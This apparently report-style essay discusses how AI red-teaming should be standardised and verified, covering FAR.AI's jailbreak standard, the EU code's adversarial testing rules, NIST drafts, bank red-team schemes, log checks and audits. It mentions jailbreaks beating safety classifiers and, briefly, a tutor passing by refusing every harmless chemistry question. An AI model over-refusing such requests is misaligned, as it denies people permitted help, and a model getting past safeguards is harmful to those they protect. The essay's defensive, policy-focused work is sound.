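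Requiring a minimum amount of effort would directly address the problem of the lazy company, but hours are easy to pad. Suppose a regulator requires 500 person-hours before each release. The tutor's company could meet the requirement by hiring two experts for 50 hours each and ten trainees to rerun last year's prompts for 40 hours each. Perhaps 100 of those hours could have exposed a new flaw. The minimum can also become the norm, so that a company that would have paid for 900 hours stops at 500. The regulator would do better to require that the testers find a flaw planted by someone outside the company, because padding the hours wouldn't help them find it.

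### FAR.AI's minimum standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard in July 2026. It covers a fixed set of attacks, made up of the leaderboard's 67 building blocks and the ways of combining them. To meet it, a developer's safeguards must ensure that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues set the bar at what several developers already achieve in products on sale, using publicly described methods, so a developer that fails can't claim that nobody knows how to meet it.

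Passing means much less. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Version 1.0 leaves out every attack that adapts to its target, including the one UK AISI had used five months earlier to beat Anthropic's classifiers.

Developers can also train their safeguards specifically to pass the test. Timm and colleagues point out that their method could generate millions of attacks for training safeguards. That would be good for security, but a filter trained on the listed combinations may resist little else, so a pass becomes less informative as developers get better at the test. FAR.AI has withheld some attacks and plans to revise the standard, and both should help. If a model blocked 99 percent of the published combinations but only 60 percent of the unpublished ones, its developer would probably have trained on the published list.

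The standard covers only harmful requests, so an AI tutor that refused every chemistry question would pass. Anyone who makes the standard compulsory should also limit how often a system may refuse harmless requests.

### What the EU code requires

The EU has the most detailed official rules, in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI). Developers of the most advanced models can follow this voluntary code to comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations.

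Under Appendix 3, companies that sign must test whether their safeguards hold "under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaking. The breadth and depth of testing must match how much the company's case for release depends on those safeguards. This is sensible because a company that says its model can't produce dangerous chemistry information even without a filter needs less evidence about the filter than one that relies on it to block such information.

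The appendix also requires adequate access, information, computing power, staff and time. Its only figure for time is an example, "at least 20 business days", described there as appropriate for most risks and methods. This figure measures calendar time rather than hours worked, so one person working an hour a day could meet it with 20 hours of work, although the separate requirement for adequate staff should rule that out.

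The code lists a PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work as signs of expertise. None of these shows that someone can break a safeguard, and a skilled jailbreaker may have none of them. Companies must normally also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they search early and find nobody qualified.

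Companies report all this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. They must describe the access and resources each team had, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to expose crude padding. If 80 percent of a team's prompts are copies of one another, five random samples will include at least two copies more than 99 percent of the time. But they usually miss rare events. If one attempt in 100 nearly succeeded, five samples would include a near miss only about 5 percent of the time.

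The code also covers null results that become outdated. A company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because evaluation methods have materially improved. A new kind of attack could well count as such an improvement. But the public may see only a summary of the report, so these rules help the AI Office more than they help ordinary readers.

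### Other official work

NIST has so far concentrated on related subjects. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a general framework that NIST planned to submit, through a US committee, as a proposal for an international standard. NIST chose not to prescribe methods because the field was changing too fast. It also noted that people in AI use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with each other and with the term's use in other fields. The outline defines testing as a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, which seems to exclude an exercise where testers invent each attack after watching the last one fail. Red-teaming would fit better under the outline's broader term, evaluation, which requires a documented method but not a fixed procedure.

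Another NIST draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks. In November 2026 the agency released two more drafts for comment. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary for attacks and defences that other standards can build on, and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. (SI stands for "super intelligence", a term in NIST's recent documents.) A shared vocabulary would make red-team reports easier to compare, but it wouldn't define how much testing is enough.

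The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its July 2026 guidance on AI 800-2. The guidance excludes all red-teaming, even automated checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but says later publications may cover such areas. The network started with automated evaluations because it expects new outside evaluators to run those first. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were developing a technical specification on AI red-teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7.

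Evaluators have also begun to write their own standards. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for third-party evaluations. These conditions help a reader judge whether outside testers could investigate and report freely, but not whether they attacked well or for long enough.

The US government completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that it covers the models' hacking abilities. But Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the metrics. If the rules are secret, a reader who learns that a model "met the framework" can't tell what it had to do, though there may be good reasons to keep the test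 questions secret.

### What a checklist did for medical trials

Medicine has tried requiring disclosure for much longer. CONSORT, a checklist first published in 1996, lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many patients dropped out. Many medical journals endorse it.

In a 2012 Cochrane review, Turner and colleagues examined 50 evaluations of the CONSORT checklist, covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures than reports in other journals, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next. In endorsing journals, 45 percent of reports described it adequately, compared with 22 percent elsewhere.

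CONSORT probably improved reporting, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because careful researchers may prefer the journals that endorse it, and few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences. Anyone planning a standard for red teams should worry that even in journals that had officially adopted the checklist, only 45 percent of reports adequately described a basic protection against bias.

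AI developers are less well placed than medical researchers to benefit from a reporting checklist. A journal editor can reject an incomplete trial report, but developers publish system cards on their own websites, with no editor to reject them. Trial researchers can also publish their full methods without helping anyone harm patients, but a red team's full methods could help attackers, so its report needs confidential checks.

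### How regulators supervise attacks on banks

Financial regulators get involved before the report is written. The Bank of England launched a scheme called CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. In both, specialists first study who is likely to attack a particular bank and how. A red team then attacks the bank's live systems in the same ways, without warning the staff who defend them.

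CBEST relies on accredited firms whose testers hold individual certificates. The EU has made red-team tests compulsory for some financial firms. Under rules it adopted in 2025, an outside red team needs at least five references from earlier work and a manager with at least five years' experience, and the attack must last at least 12 weeks. Officials follow the exercise from the planning stage, so they can object to a scope that leaves out the bank's weakest system. Afterwards the authority attests that the test met the requirements, but not that the bank is secure.

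AI developers could also copy the "leg-up" from TIBER-EU. If the red team gets stuck, the few insiders who know about the test can give it help, such as a working login, so that it doesn't spend the remaining weeks trying to get in. The tutor's company could do the same by switching off the filter for testers who can't get past it, provided that the report records when it did so.

Other parts of the schemes would be hard to transfer to AI. A bank's core systems last for years, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 12 weeks after Fable 5. A 12-week TIBER-style attack that began on the day Fable 5 launched would have ended on the day its successor came out. Regulators would have to test before release, which delays the product, or concentrate on safeguards that carry over from one model to the next. Success is also clearer in a bank, where the team either reached the payment system or did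 not, while a person or a model has to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. And because the authorities keep individual results confidential, outsiders can't easily check how well the schemes work or learn from them how to write a public report.

### Checking the hours

Suppose a red-team report states that six people spent 900 hours over five weeks. The simplest way to make this claim checkable is to keep a timestamped log of every prompt, which shows when the testers were active and how varied their attacks were. The log doesn't show the hours they spent reading or thinking, so an inspector should expect gaps and ask for notes that explain them.

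An inspector doesn't need to read all of a red team's logs. If the team invented the logs for 5 of its 25 working days, an inspector who checks 5 days at random has a 71 percent chance of picking at least one invented day. Checking 10 days raises the chance to 94 percent. These figures assume that the inspector can recognise an invented day, which is harder now that a language model can produce thousands of plausible prompts. Comparing the logs with records from the company's servers helps, because a forger would have to make the two match.

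The EU code forbids companies to store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. This protects the testers, since a company that watched them could quietly block their attacks before the test was over. It also means the testers may hold the only full copy of the logs. Each evening, they could send a third party a digital fingerprint of the log file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The third party would learn nothing about the attacks, and the testers couldn't rewrite the record later without leaving a mismatch. A matching fingerprint would show only that nobody changed the logs after the fingerprint was sent, so the quality of the testing would still have to be judged separately.

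A company could also cheat by commissioning three exercises and reporting only the one that found nothing. A standard could prevent this by requiring companies to register every exercise before it starts, including the target, the planned hours and the rule for success. The registry could keep these details private and publish only the number of exercises.

Experience in medicine suggests that somebody has to compare the reports with the registry. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked whether 67 trials had reported the outcomes that the researchers had said in advance they would measure. The trials appeared in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines. They found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 trials and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters. A red team has better reasons than a medical researcher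 to depart from its plan, so an inspector should accept changes to the attacks but question changes to the definition of success.

A second team checks how well the first team searched, as well as whether it searched at all. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the first team had an 80 percent or a 10 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. If a second team finds a serious flaw that the first team missed in the same version, the probability that the first team had the 80 percent chance falls from 50 to 18 percent. The second team doesn't have to repeat all 900 hours, and the company shouldn't know in advance which exercises a second team will check.

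Under the EU code, companies must give a number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, or delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. An exaggerated report is riskier for a company if outsiders can soon test the same model and publish what they find.

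### Auditors with access

Auditors could combine these checks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims using confidential records, staff interviews and access to the models. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, where auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

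An AAL-1 auditor might confirm that the claimed 900 hours match the logs the company handed over. An AAL-2 auditor would have a better chance of discovering an exercise the company hadn't mentioned, by interviewing staff or reading internal records. Neither could rule out fraud by a company determined to deceive them. A report described as "independently audited" should therefore give the level of the audit.

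Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An audit of the tutor would then expire when the company retrained the filter, instead of staying on its website for years.

A company that pays for an audit and can choose the auditor will be tempted to pick a lenient one. The paper recommends standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" with power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. The proposal is easier to trust because the oversight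 would bind those organisations too.

### Who could insist on a standard

A government can make a standard binding by law, but buyers could act sooner because they need no new legislation. A school district, for example, could refuse to buy the tutor without a full report on its red-teaming. FAR.AI suggests that governments make its Minimal Standard a condition of public contracts. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of such contracts, with stronger requirements in fields such as health and defence. Insurers might be even stricter, because an insurer that covers harm caused by the tutor can lose money if it trusts a report that claims more hours of testing than were worked.

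Buyers will mostly demand evidence about harms to themselves. A school buying an AI tutor cares whether it upsets pupils or leaks their essays. If a stranger uses the tutor to poison someone in another city, the school is barely affected, so it has little reason to pay more for a tutor whose makers searched hard for that flaw. Regulators will probably have to set the standard for the most dangerous harms.

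### Fixed templates or flexible principles

People who want better reports disagree about how exact a standard should be. A fixed template requires the same facts from every team in the same form, so readers can compare answers and easily see what was left blank. Principles such as the EU's "adequate" time leave more room for evasion, since one company could spend three days and another three months, and both could claim to comply.

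The case for setting principles rather than a list of methods is that methods go out of date. The chairs of the EU code recommended reviewing it on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases. If the code had listed the required attacks when it came out in July 2025, a review after two years would have added UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers 17 months after it was announced in February 2026. Companies could meanwhile have passed with attacks that they knew to be weak. The code instead requires "state-of-the-art" methods, which it defines as the forefront of research and beyond best practice. That wording covers new attacks as they appear, but it leaves unclear whether the state of the art includes an attack that takes an expert several weeks to reproduce.

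A detailed template also takes up a larger share of a small team's time. Measuring a judge's error rates by labelling 200 answers at two minutes each takes almost seven hours, which adds less than 1 percent to a 900-hour exercise but a third to a 20-hour one. Outside evaluators are often short of money, as the international network acknowledges, and a demanding standard could leave the work to a few large firms that all test the same way. Vague principles also take small teams time, because someone has to work out what "adequate" means and defend the answer.

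Much of this disagreement goes away if the standard fixes what a report must disclose and leaves the choice of attacks to the testers. The hours spent, the access testers had, the rule for counting an attack as successful and the judge's error rates will matter to readers whichever attacks are current. Brundage and colleagues favour a similar division for audits, in which the process and report structure are standard but auditors choose their methods. Lists of attacks that every system should withstand are still useful, but they belong in a separate document that its publisher can revise every few months.

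Even a good template shouldn't apply to everyone. A student who finds one working jailbreak should only have to give enough detail for the developer to reproduce it, because a longer form might discourage the student from reporting it.
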